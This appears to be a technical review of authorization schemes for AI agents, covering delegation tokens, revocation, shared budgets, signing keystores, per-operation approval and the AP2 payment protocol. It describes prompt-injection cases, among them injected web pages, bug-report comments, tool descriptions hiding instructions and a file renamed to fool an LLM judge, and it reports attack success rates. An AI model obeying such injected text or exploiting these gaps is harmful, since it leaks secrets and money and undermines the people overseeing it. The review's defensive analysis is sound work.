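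The budget has no such second safeguard, and the March version checked it incorrectly. It wrote the ceiling as a Datalog check that compared the limit with whatever budget figure was available during verification, instead of with the ceiling in the previous block. Prakash explains in the August revision that such a check either refuses valid tokens or, if the service supplies a small enough figure, always passes. The March paper had reported that both of its implementations refused all 100 attempts to widen a grant, including some that raised the budget. Those refusals are weak evidence that the comparison worked, because a check that may refuse valid tokens will refuse widened ones too.

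The August revision also corrects the March paper's broader claim that narrowing is cryptographically enforced. Prakash now says the signatures show that successive key holders added the blocks in order, but not that each grant was within the previous one. A service that checks only the signatures will accept a chain in which an agent widened its own authority. To prevent this, the service has to compare each grant with the previous one correctly for every kind of limit.

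Even a correct comparison only checks each new token's ceiling against its parent's. The token doesn't record spending, so the coding agent, with its $500 ceiling, could give ten testing agents tokens for $100 each. All ten would pass, though together they allow $1,000 of spending.

### Who is holding the token

AIP tokens are bearer tokens, and Prakash tells implementers not to describe a successful check as proof of who presented the token. He leaves that proof to other mechanisms, such as DPoP-style request signatures. Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026) make proof of key possession part of their protocol in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*. Requiring that proof seems the better default for agents, since language models sometimes repeat what they have been given, which could include a token.

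The names of intermediate agents in an AIP token may also be unreliable. Prakash describes each delegation block as signed with the delegating agent's own key, but in an ordinary Biscuit chain the holder signs the next block with a temporary key that came with the token. Only the second of Prakash's seven steps compares a key with a published identity, and only for the issuer named in block 0. Someone who steals the coding agent's token might therefore be able to add a block in that agent's name. A service that relies on these names should also check the agents' keys.

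### Speed and simulated attacks

Checking a short AIP token takes only 0.049 milliseconds with Prakash's Rust program and 0.189 with the Python one, averaged over 1,000 runs. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to a chained token. After five delegations, the token is still under 2.5 kilobytes, and both programs check it in less than a millisecond.

Prakash also timed a complete task in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, creating, narrowing and checking the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds on average, or 0.086% of the total time of about 2.7 seconds. Everything except the model ran on one laptop-class machine with local networking, so the token time excludes delays between data centres, such as those from fetching another company's published keys.

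These results show that AIP's cryptography won't slow agents down, but they are a weak argument against OAuth because Prakash compared AIP with no authentication and left a comparison with OAuth for future work. If a request to an authorisation server took 50 milliseconds, it would add less than 2% to a task like this one. A better argument for offline narrowing is that it doesn't depend on a central server.

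The security test made 100 attempts at each of six attacks, and AIP refused all 600:

- an agent with permission to search tries to send email
- an agent delegates a second time when only one delegation is allowed
- an agent presents a token that expired a minute ago
- the service checks a token against an unrelated key
- an agent delegates without giving a reason
- someone changes a character in a token

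Prakash also tested ordinary signed tokens, which stopped four of the six. They missed the extra delegation and the blank reason, which break rules that AIP introduced. An ordinary token could also include a delegation limit and a reason, if the services receiving it agreed to check them. The 600 tests are closer to six, because software that applies a fixed rule normally gives the same answer every time. They are useful for catching programming mistakes.

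None of the six involves an agent that someone has tricked into misusing a valid token. Suppose the testing agent also has a search tool, and a web page instructs it to search for the passwords it has seen in the code. The agent would send the passwords to the search service in a request that its token permits. Prakash says the token can't prevent misuse within its scope, collusion between agents, or the replay of a stolen token before it expires. A narrow token still limits the damage, since the testing agent in this example can't push code. The AIP tests didn't run real models against injected instructions, which would be necessary to measure how much a narrow token limits the damage.

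### A comparison scored by the author

Prakash compares AIP with ten other approaches on seven properties: checking tokens with public keys, letting holders narrow them, expressing detailed policies, working across several agent protocols, linking results to the authority behind them, avoiding blockchains and heavy infrastructure, and suiting short-lived agents. AIP gets full marks on all seven, and no other approach gets full marks on more than four. Prakash chose the properties and awarded the marks himself, and supporters of the other systems could dispute many of them.

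OAuth's supporters would concede that a holder can't narrow a token, but would dispute the March paper's claim that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, because nested "act" fields can record it. Prakash's August revision itself describes token exchange as producing a narrower token that names the acting party.

Prakash gives macaroons no credit for policy and says their caveats can't express time limits, but a time limit is one of the main examples in the original paper by Birgisson and colleagues. They also say they have proved that macaroons are at least as expressive as SPKI/SDSI, an older system of public-key certificates. AIP's recommended setting offers only four kinds of rule, all of which macaroons could express: permitted tools, budget, number of delegations and expiry.

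UCAN, short for User Controlled Authorization Networks, also lets holders narrow tokens and check them with public keys. Prakash says a UCAN token contains the earlier tokens in its chain, so it grows quickly with each delegation. He also rates UCAN lower on infrastructure because it names parties with decentralised identifiers (DIDs), most kinds of which depend on a blockchain. Some kinds don't, including did:jwk, which Subramanian and Sengupta's design uses. In did:jwk, the public key itself serves as the identifier, much as in AIP's names for short-lived agents.

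Biscuit's supporters might object to its inclusion in the table, because it scores lower for lacking protocol rules and records of results, which a token format doesn't try to provide. The Eclipse Foundation says that an OAuth system can issue Biscuit tokens, so a company could keep its central login and still let agents narrow the permissions they receive. The table doesn't include that combination, which may be the most practical option for a company that already uses OAuth.

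The table also leaves out proof of possession, where AIP would fail and OAuth with DPoP would pass. Prakash is more candid in the August revision, which measures AIP against nine requirements that M. Reece drew up for delegation between organisations. Prakash counts seven as met, some with conditions. The two unmet requirements are proof of possession and checking the principal's own rights. If the developer had never been allowed to push to the billing repository, AIP's token wouldn't show it, and the forge would have to look it up.

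Prakash also counts verification between organisations as met, because a service can fetch the issuer's public key from the web without any prior arrangement, so the two companies' login systems don't need to recognise each other. But a testing service that has confirmed the developer's signature still needs a reason to run $100 worth of tests, such as an account it can charge. Subramanian and Sengupta observe that a bank or similar service must have registered the user's public key before it can recognise the tokens the user's agents present. AIP makes such a relationship easier to use through a chain of agents, but doesn't create it.

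### Use so far

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a similar approach. Its "delegation capability tokens" would be based on macaroons, and one agent could narrow a token before passing it to another. According to Prakash, the proposal had no protocol or reference implementation as of March, and none appears to have followed. An implementation using ordinary macaroons would have the shared-key problem wherever several companies had to check the same token.

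Prakash has released open-source versions of AIP in Python and Rust that accept each other's tokens, and uses the protocol in JamJet, a system for running agents. In March he had not yet deployed it in a production system with several agents and real users. The August revision is an individual submission to the IETF and expires on 20 February 2027 unless he renews it.

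## Withdrawing authority and counting shared budgets

A service can check an AIP token without contacting anyone, but the token contains only what each agent signed when it passed on the work. The service can't tell from the token whether the developer has since withdrawn the grant, or how much of a shared budget other agents have already spent. Somebody has to keep a current record of both, and services that use the record depend on whoever keeps it.

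### Checking the whole chain at each request

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) describe a system that keeps its record in a gateway between agents and their tools. The agent requests permission for each tool call and declares a purpose from a fixed list. If the request fits the policy, a policy engine issues a signed token for that agent, session, action and resource, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In their sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

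An agent can delegate its token to a sub-agent in the same session. The new token must keep the same action and resource, and its lifetime and number of calls can't exceed the parent's. Suppose the coding agent delegates the right to run tests to a testing agent, which delegates it to a helper. When the helper requests a test run, the gateway works back from the last grant (the leaf) to the first (the root):

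1. It checks that the testing agent signed the helper's grant, that nobody has revoked it, and that it is no wider than the testing agent's own grant was at the time.
2. It makes the same three checks on the testing agent's grant from the coding agent.
3. It checks the coding agent's original token with the policy engine's public key.

The gateway rechecks every grant in the chain on each request and refuses the request if any grant fails. If the developer revokes the testing agent's grant, the helper's next request fails even though its own token is genuine and unexpired. Under OAuth token exchange, revoking that grant wouldn't by default make the helper's request fail.

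AgentCap can also revoke authority automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, which falls by 30% after every refused request or other anomaly. By default, an agent loses its write permissions after two anomalies and all its permissions after three.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on all 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo and on 1,054 from InjecAgent, another set of simulated tasks with injected instructions. They ran each case with and without AgentCap.

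| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without / with | Tasks completed under attack, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% / 5.1% | 73.6% / 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% / 0% | 75.7% / 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% / 8.6% | 74.1% / 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% / 0% | 73.0% / 65.4% |

These are large reductions, though each figure comes from a single run. Without an attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. A company would often have to write its policies before knowing what its staff will ask for.

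The benchmarks are also weak evidence about delegation, because each task involves only one agent. AgentCap's success on them depends on other rules, such as refusing a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. The evidence on delegation comes from small scripted scenarios, in which the gateway refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level delegation chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds.

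### How long a revoked token keeps working

An offline check uses only the token, the issuer's public key and the clock, so it cannot detect that a token has been revoked. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for offline tokens, leaves it to the surrounding system to deliver revocations to services or keep token lifetimes short.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) estimates the possible damage by multiplying the agent's call rate by the token's lifetime. An agent making four calls a second can make 4 × 900 = 3,600 calls before a 15-minute token expires. If services download a list of revoked tokens every 30 seconds, the maximum falls to 4 × 30 = 120. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) adds the time a revocation takes to reach the service, so a two-second delay in publishing the list would raise the maximum to 4 × 32 = 128.

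| Method | Most calls after revocation | Added delay | Dependence on a central service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute expiry | 3,600 | almost none | needed for renewal every 15 minutes |
| 5-minute expiry | 1,200 | a renewal every 5 minutes | needed for renewal every 5 minutes |
| List refreshed every 30 seconds | 120 | none on most calls | needed every 30 seconds |
| New token after 50 calls | 50 | a renewal every 12.5 seconds | needed every 12.5 seconds |
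| Check on every call | close to 0 | a network request per call | needed all the time |

Subramanian and Sengupta suggest the five-minute lifetime as one option for their capability tokens. Checking for revocation on every call is safest, but if each check took 50 milliseconds, it would use a fifth of the time between this agent's calls. Some calls could still be accepted after revocation, because a request and a revocation may be in transit at the same moment.

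Parakhin favours limiting the number of calls, because a faster agent then reaches the limit sooner but can't make more calls. In a simulation of one agent making 100 calls per time step, a token that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls, and a 50-call limit allowed 50. These results follow directly from the simulation's settings, because the agent worked at a constant speed. In a simulation of ten slower agents, expiry allowed about 30 unauthorised calls and a 60-call limit allowed about 32, partly because the tokens were already close to expiring at revocation.

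A call limit works only if something outside the agent's control keeps the count. If five services accept the same token, limited to 50 calls, and each counts separately, the agent can make 250 calls. Parakhin also acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most harmful 50 calls, and deleting a repository takes only one.

Services also need a rule for when they can't reach the central record. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommends refusing the request unless the designers have justified an exception, such as emergency access. This is safer, but if the revocation server fails, every service that relies on it fails too. A reasonable compromise would be to use a 30-second list for pushing branches, which people can easily undo, and check every payment or deletion individually. Neither method would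 help if nobody revoked the right token, as happened at Cline, which makes a coding agent.

### A budget that nobody adds up

As with AIP's budget ceilings, grants that are each within the limit can together exceed it. If the coding agent has $100 for test runs and gives two testing agents $60 each, both tokens pass every check, but the testing agents can spend $120 in total.

*Global Coherence* (2026) states the general result that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help, because none of them includes the total. AgentCap's delegation rule has the same limitation. It compares each sub-agent's number of calls with its parent's, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no check that adds up what several sub-agents receive.

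One solution is to set fixed quotas that add up to the budget, such as $50 for each testing agent. Services can enforce these separately, but an agent that needs $60 can't use money the other leaves unspent. Somebody also has to check that the quotas add up to the budget, because a service that receives only one agent's token can't.

In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for running agents, ordinary software divides the budget and subtracts each sub-agent's share from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent minus $50 would have raised the parent's allowance from $100 to $150. The next version fixed this.

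The other solution is a shared ledger, which records all spending in one place. Before a purchase, the ledger must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, both testing agents could see $100 available and each reserve $60. *FactGate* (2026), which limits how much data agents can obtain, uses one ledger for the original grant and every grant that descends from it. An agent therefore gains no extra allowance by creating more sub-agents, and revoking the original grant blocks new queries from all of them. In the prototype, a person must approve every sub-agent's grant.

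A ledger lets agents use the whole budget, but they can't spend anything when the ledger is unavailable. This adds little new risk for a company that already checks for revocation on every payment, since the same service can also keep the ledger.

### Keeping a session's history

Some limits apply to combinations of actions. The coding agent may need to read a file of stored passwords and to comment on the public bug report, but a company wouldn't want it to do both in one session. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a gateway outside the model to record which types of action a session has included. The gateway blocks any action that would complete a prohibited pair or longer sequence.

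The gateway also tracks the session's budgets, which include computing cost, the number of irreversible actions and a score for potential damage. When an agent delegates, the gateway gives the sub-agent only the permissions that its parent and its role both have. The sub-agent also inherits any prohibited combinations and starts with at least as much of the budget already used as its parent. If the coding agent has spent $70 of its $100, a new sub-agent starts with at least $70 counted as spent. However, Muruaga's proof that delegation never increases potential damage covers only one chain of delegation at a time. To stop two sub-agents from each spending $60 of the same $100 budget, the gateway would also need to charge both to a common total.

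Muruaga also proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, under three assumptions:

- For every prohibited outcome, the list contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires.
- The gateway decides on one action at a time.
- The list doesn't change during the session.

The proof relies on the gateway handling one request at a time. When an agent requests the second action in a pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses. If the gateway handled two requests at once, one sub-agent could read the passwords while another posted the comment, and neither check would find the other action in the history. The same problem occurs when two agents read a balance before either has spent anything.

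The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy because someone has to list every dangerous combination in advance. With a complete list, the gateway blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in InjecAgent. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of those cases succeeded. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of attacks that caused direct harm succeeded because they needed only one permitted action. AgentCap addresses some of these cases by checking where sensitive values, such as a payment recipient, came from.

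Muruaga also ran a test on AgentDojo assuming worst-case model behavior, inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The rules blocked every attempt to send data or money to an attacker, whereas 75% to 100% of these attempts had succeeded without them. In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rules reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions and by 13.9 when nobody could.

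The history covers only one session, so an attacker who gets the agent to save the passwords in one session and post them in the next will succeed. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation. A longer history would catch more such attacks but also block more legitimate work, since an agent that once read a confidential file might never be able to send an outside message again.

### Sub-agents with more than one source of authority

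So far each sub-agent has had one parent, but agents in a company may share a specialist. Suppose the company authorises a release agent and a billing agent. Both delegate to the same testing agent, which delegates to a helper:

- company → release agent → testing agent
- company → billing agent → testing agent
- testing agent → helper

The company then revokes the release agent's grant to the testing agent. Software that revokes everything below that grant would stop the testing agent and its helper, although the billing agent still needs both. Under VERA, an agent keeps its access as long as at least one unrevoked path connects it to a trusted starting point. The path through the billing agent remains, so the testing agent and its helper keep their access. If the company later revokes the billing agent's grant too, both lose it.

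Liu and colleagues express the rule as a difference between two sets:

```
agents that lose access =
    agents reachable before the revocation
    minus agents reachable after it
```

Software needs to calculate the effect of simultaneous revocations together. Neither of the two revocations above removes anyone's access on its own, so software that calculated each one separately and combined the results would leave the testing agent active. In about 21% of tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have lost access.

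Liu and colleagues also ran controlled workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA always preserved the agent's access and the simple method always removed it. Revoking only the agents in the company's own records can remove too little access, because the company may miss a sub-agent run by a supplier.

The rule is sensible for companies where either parent can authorise the work alone. It would be wrong where both must approve, and Liu and colleagues say that such policies and k-of-n rules need a different calculation. VERA also determines only who should lose access, not how soon, because it leaves the delivery of revocations to another system.

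The testing agent may have to drop some of its work even when it should keep its access. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a shared agent could otherwise use its remaining permission to continue a job for a parent that no longer has authority. They require the system either to move the job explicitly to the other parent's authority, if that is sufficient, or to end it.

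### Work that outlives its permission

Revocation may also come too late to stop work an agent has already ordered. In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with another company. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms the agent's program has stopped. But the message is still in the queue, so a remote worker can pick it up and complete the reservation. A gateway like AgentCap's wouldn't prevent this if it had approved the request before the revocation.

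Zhu and Wang propose numbering each period of authority and having every service refuse old numbers at the moment an action would take effect. The system must also account for messages still travelling between services. In their simulated tests, late actions went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only ended the period of authority centrally, but failed when the services also refused the old number. Every service must cooperate, and if one can't report what it has accepted or block old requests, the system must report the result as unknown.

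Retries create a similar problem for budgets. Suppose a testing agent reserves $60 of a $100 budget and orders tests, but receives no reply. The ledger treats the order as failed and releases the $60, which lets another agent spend $60. The first order then completes, bringing total spending to $120 even though a shared ledger approved every purchase. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore requires the money to stay reserved until there is proof that the order had no effect. This is safe but can tie up money indefinitely if the service never replies.

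Services often prevent duplicate orders by giving each order an identifier and ignoring repeats. Zhou and Zhang point out that this may fail with agents. After a timeout, an agent may change the order, split it in two or use another supplier, and the new request won't have the old identifier.

Data that an agent has already read is even harder to control. Revoking access to the customer database stops further queries, but copies may remain in the agent's context, in its saved files or with other agents. A company can delete or restrict the use of copies it controls, but it can't recall information that has reached an outsider.

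Bucci's draft treats many of these failures as one problem, in which authority is valid when issued but no longer valid when an agent uses it. The draft calls one form of this "ghost execution", where a credential keeps working after its purpose has ended. If another developer fixes the billing bug, the coding agent's token still passes every check, and automatic renewal could keep the agent working all night. Short token lifetimes solve this only if the issuer checks at each renewal that the task is still open. For a bug fix that would be fairly easy, since the forge records whether the bug report is closed.

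Bucci also wants services to consider whether the person behind the agent can still direct or stop it. The draft describes five conditions, from normal availability to permanent incapacity, and would restrict the agent or transfer authority to a designated person as the person's condition worsens. This matters for an agent that manages an elderly person's money, for example. But inferring someone's condition from signs such as responsiveness and changes in behaviour, as the draft proposes, would require close monitoring and could lock out someone who was on holiday. The draft also leaves open who would have the authority to judge this.

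## Letting an agent request signatures without holding the key

Revoking an agent's token does little if the agent has already leaked a private key. Anyone with a copy can keep making valid signatures until every service stops accepting that key. Coding agents often work on machines where keys are stored in ordinary files, so a successful prompt injection can lead to a stolen key. The remedy is to keep the key elsewhere and make the agent request each signature.

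According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the web version of its coding agent, Claude Code, runs in an isolated environment that never contains the user's signing keys or credentials for git, the program that records changes to code. A proxy outside that environment checks each git request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real credential.

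*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) puts the key in a hardware keystore, a chip or device that creates a private key internally and gives out only signatures. The hardware can't check whether a request reflects what the user wants, so offering it to an agent as a tool creates a confused deputy, a component that can be tricked into misusing its authority. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) finds a similar problem in common agent frameworks, which by default treat giving an agent a tool as permission to use it. Sambrook and Sovio therefore place a signing service between the agent and the hardware.

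### How the service handles a request

1. The developer registers the agent and the keystore once. The agent's entry contains its public key and the tools it may use.
2. At each turn of the conversation, the agent's program opens a new session through a key exchange, a procedure that gives two parties a shared secret. This uses up a one-time key, so an attacker can't replay it.
3. The program receives an encrypted session token containing the agent's identity, its permitted tools, an expiry time, a maximum number of signatures and the exact words of the developer's request. The agent can't change those words later. In the tests, a token allowed 15 signatures in 300 seconds.
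4. When the agent requests a signature, ordinary code checks the tool and the number of signatures left. If the developer approved specific content beforehand, the code also checks its hash.
5. A small language model judges whether the request matches the developer's words. Unless it refuses, a person must confirm the request if the model was unsure, if the session has taken in untrusted material, or if there is no approved hash. The service treats silence as refusal.
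6. The hardware computes the signature, and the service passes it to the agent.
7. The service records the event.

Sambrook and Sovio attacked the session directly by replaying a key exchange, altering a token, rewriting the developer's words and trying to exceed the signature limit. All 80 attempts failed. The audit record is weaker because the prototype keeps an ordinary log that an intruder could edit without leaving a trace. Sambrook and Sovio recommend signed or hash-linked entries for real deployments.

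### Approving a patch before it exists

Suppose the developer has already reviewed an exact patch for the billing bug and wants the agent only to apply and commit it. Before the agent starts, the developer's software registers the hash of the approved content, using a command that the agent can't call. If a comment on the bug report then leads the agent to add a line that leaks passwords, the hash no longer matches, and the service rejects the request within a millisecond without needing to analyze what the extra line does.

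This precision makes the method rigid. For a commit, the service signs a hash of all the files together with the commit message, so the developer must also decide the message in advance. If a colleague changes an unrelated file in the meantime, the hash won't match even though the patch is the same. The signature doesn't cover the time or the previous commit, and git can't verify it without further engineering.

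In the second example, the developer asks the agent to find the bug and write the fix. No patch exists yet, so there is no hash to register. The service can still limit the agent's tools and the number of signatures, but those limits apply equally to good and bad patches. Fetching a web page triggers the check for untrusted material, but reading a local file doesn't, so malicious text in the repository could go unnoticed unless the developer had marked the session beforehand. The language model receives the file's name, its size and part of its hash, but not its contents. The remaining safeguard is the person, who has to confirm every signature.

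Every scheme that binds approval to content has three options, each with a drawback, whatever hardware it uses. A person can approve the exact content before the agent starts, which leaves the agent little to decide. A person can approve the content after the agent finishes, but they have to read it, and an attacker may have influenced what the agent wrote. Or a person can approve a description, such as "changes to the billing code only". Software can check that a change fits the description, but a harmful change can fit it too.

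Sambrook and Sovio suggest applying the same principle to payments by having the user fix the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. This works if the user already knows both. If the agent has to find the amount in the invoice, this approach has the same problem that *Beyond OAuth* has with "pay the bill in this file".

### Testing the easy case and the hard one

The main experiment combined three signing tasks with four injected goals. Sambrook and Sovio ran each of the 12 combinations on three publicly available models, four times with the protections and four times without, for a total of 144 protected and 144 unprotected runs. They told the models to follow all instructions so that the models' own caution wouldn't affect the comparison. Attacks succeeded in 18.1% of the unprotected runs and none of the protected ones.

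Three of the four attack goals were to get a different file signed. In the unprotected runs for these goals, the keystore was still in place and only the checks were off. Of 108 attacks, 18 succeeded, so keeping the key out of the agent's reach didn't prevent its misuse. The fourth goal was to steal the key. Without protection, the key was in a file the agent could read, and the agent revealed it in 8 of 36 runs. With the keystore, there was no such file.

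The researchers registered the correct hash before every protected run, so any other file was certain to fail the comparison. The zero therefore confirms only that the code works when somebody has approved the content in advance, as in the first git example.

A second experiment is closer to the other git example. A compromised tool server hid instructions in a tool's description, and nobody had registered a hash. In 30 runs each, two models signed the attacker's file 86.7% and 100% of the time without protection, and never when the service required a person's confirmation. The language model acting as judge had approved every signing request. But no person took part in these attack tests, so the requests timed out, and the service counted each timeout as a refusal.

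Real people would probably do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of these are probably for safe, routine commands. In an Anthropic test described by Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so a developer may be more careful when asked once about a finished patch than when asked about each signature.

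Sambrook and Sovio also tested the judge alone. The user asked for a signature on "contract.txt" and the attacker substituted another file. The judge refused the substitute in all 60 trials when it was called "appendix_b.txt", but in none when the attacker renamed it "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". A stronger model that could read the document might do better, but it would be reading text written by the attacker. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the judge is useful only for reducing how many questions people are asked.

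When the hash is approved and no judge is used, a signature takes about 10 milliseconds on the software emulator used for the main tests and 350 milliseconds on a real security chip. Using the judge adds about a second. When 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 requests failed, mainly because sessions expired while agents waited. The design suits occasional signatures on releases or documents better than constant use.

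### Asking the user about each operation

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that binds approval to content after the agent has proposed it. The protocol covers any stored secret, including passwords for other services. A custodian program, separate from the agent, holds the secrets in encrypted form.

Suppose the coding agent wants to order a test run. It sends its usual request with a placeholder where the secret would go. The system converts this into a standard description, *o*, which states the secret to use, the action, its details, the expiry time and the permitted number of uses. The custodian adds a random value, *r*, that works only once. The developer's device displays the description, and the developer approves it with a passkey, a signing key protected by the device. The device signs this value:

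```
b = H(label || r || H(o))
```

H is a hash function, the bars join pieces of data, and the label identifies the protocol. If anyone changes the order from 20 runs to 200, H(o) changes and the signature fails. The same approval releases a key that the custodian needs to decrypt its secrets. The custodian then sends the request itself and gives the agent only the result.

In the second git example, the agent could write its fix first and then ask the developer to approve that exact fix. Yu and colleagues require an approval to sign to specify the exact hash, the intended recipient and the context in which the signature is valid. Sambrook and Sovio's commit signature would not meet this requirement. It does not specify the repository or the previous commit, so someone could attach it to a different commit with the same files and message.

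The developer can't tell from a hash what a patch changes, so the device has to display the patch and the developer has to read it. The guarantee also depends on the device showing every detail that matters and on both sides encoding the description identically. If two different orders produced the same encoding, one approval would cover both.

Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting secrets in the custodian's memory while it uses them, requires special hardware. A call took 1.21 milliseconds, 0.76 milliseconds more than sending the secret directly, but the test used a simulated passkey and excluded the time a person would need to decide whether to approve the call. The researchers leave measuring the burden of approval to future work.

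To reduce that burden, users can approve unlimited use until a set time, for example to let an agent read an inbox. The approval then covers a type of request instead of one exact request. The custodian also must keep the decryption key until the approval expires, which gives an intruder more time to steal it.

### Asking the user about permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) asks users to approve OAuth scopes instead of individual operations. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of types of call it permits, and finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. The user can allow any new scope once, for the session or always. The agent receives only a session token, which a proxy replaces with the user's real credential for each permitted call.

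In one example, the user asks the agent to answer an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deletion needs a broader scope, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. If the email had told the agent to send the reply to a different address, the permission to send mail would have covered it. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the granted scopes, so that MiniScope asks the user fewer questions.

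The researchers tested MiniScope on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1% to 6% to the running time. When commercial language models chose the scopes themselves, they found the least permissive set in only 70% to 83% of cases. The researchers also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, could make 50 types of call when 32 would have been enough, and could change or delete emails although its interface advertised only reading.

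The set of permissions that allows the fewest types of call isn't always the only reasonable choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, have several minimal sets of permissions, each allowing different operations, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. Counting types of call gives a way to choose between these sets, but it would favor a scope that permits one dangerous call over one that permits two harmless calls.

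In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such systems by their wrongful refusals and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. Neither MiniScope nor SUDP has yet been tested with real users.

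### Stealing a key and misusing it

A thief who steals a key can sign anything, anywhere, until other people stop trusting that key. An agent that misuses a keystore can sign only during a session, with permitted tools and up to a limit. This is a large improvement, but one signature may be all an attacker needs. A signed malicious release stays valid after the developer ends the session, and its signature looks like all the others. After a theft, the company can replace the key and treat every later signature as suspect, but after misuse it has to work out which signatures were bad. In Sambrook and Sovio's prototype, it would have to rely on a log that an intruder could have edited.

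The protection also disappears if the agent can reach the key by another route. Zhou and Zhang note that designs of this kind depend on every use of the key going through the intermediary. Sambrook and Sovio's keystore can connect directly to git so that people can sign their commits as usual, but this connection skips all the checks. An agent that can run commands on the same machine could get a signature by typing "git commit". Sambrook and Sovio therefore tell companies to give people and agents separate keys and to keep the direct connection off any machine an agent can use.

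The intermediary becomes an attractive target. An intruder who controls the signing service couldn't copy the key, but could skip the checks and request any signature, unless other key holders also have to sign. A thief can't use SUDP's stored data without a user's approval, but the custodian decrypts its store of secrets in memory during each approved use, and an intruder present at that moment could copy them. MiniScope's proxy is the most exposed of the three, because it holds working credentials for all the user's connected services and can use them without the user present.

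These intermediaries should still be easier to defend than the agent because, apart from the judge in the signing service, they run fixed code that doesn't take instructions from bug reports or emails. But if a company uses one intermediary for all its agents, a single break-in could expose all their credentials.

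## Signed mandates for purchases by agents

When an agent shops for a user, the shop wants proof that the user authorised the order, and the company holding the user's card wants proof that the user authorised the payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides both through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. The agent doesn't need the card number, because a digital wallet or similar service keeps it and releases a payment token for a single purchase after checking the mandate. Sambrook and Sovio's service similarly keeps a signing key away from the agent.

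Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it released the current version, 0.2, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the main addition as payments that an agent makes while the user is away. The FIDO Alliance (2026) assigned further work on the protocol to its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa.

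### The parties and their documents

AP2 divides a purchase among several parties:

- The user wants something bought.
- The shopping agent looks for products, puts together an order and pays.
- The trusted surface is a screen, for example in a banking app, where the user reads and approves a mandate. It must run ordinary code, with no language model involved.
- The credentials provider, typically a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details.
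- The merchant prepares the order and delivers the goods.
- The merchant's payment processor charges the card.
- The issuer is the bank that gave the user the card, and it approves the payment through a card network.

One company can fill several of these roles. A company that sells a shopping agent could also supply the trusted surface and the wallet. The user would then depend on that company to keep its own agent away from the approval screen and the stored cards.

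A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may pay. Each has an open stage, which sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed stage, which covers one particular order.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, for the merchant | acceptable products, quantities and merchants | the exact order |
| Payment mandate, for the wallet, card network and payment processor | price range, payees, cards and dates | the exact amount, payee and card |

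A user who is present sees the final order and approves both closed mandates directly. An ordinary web checkout would often work just as well then, according to AP2's own documentation. The open stage is for purchases the user won't be there to approve.

### Buying running shoes overnight

Suppose a user wants running shoes for under $120 from either of two shops, and leaves an agent to find them overnight.

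1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable shoes, a quantity of one and the two shops. The payment mandate sets a maximum of 11,999 cents and names the same shops and the user's card. Both contain the agent's public key and an expiry time.
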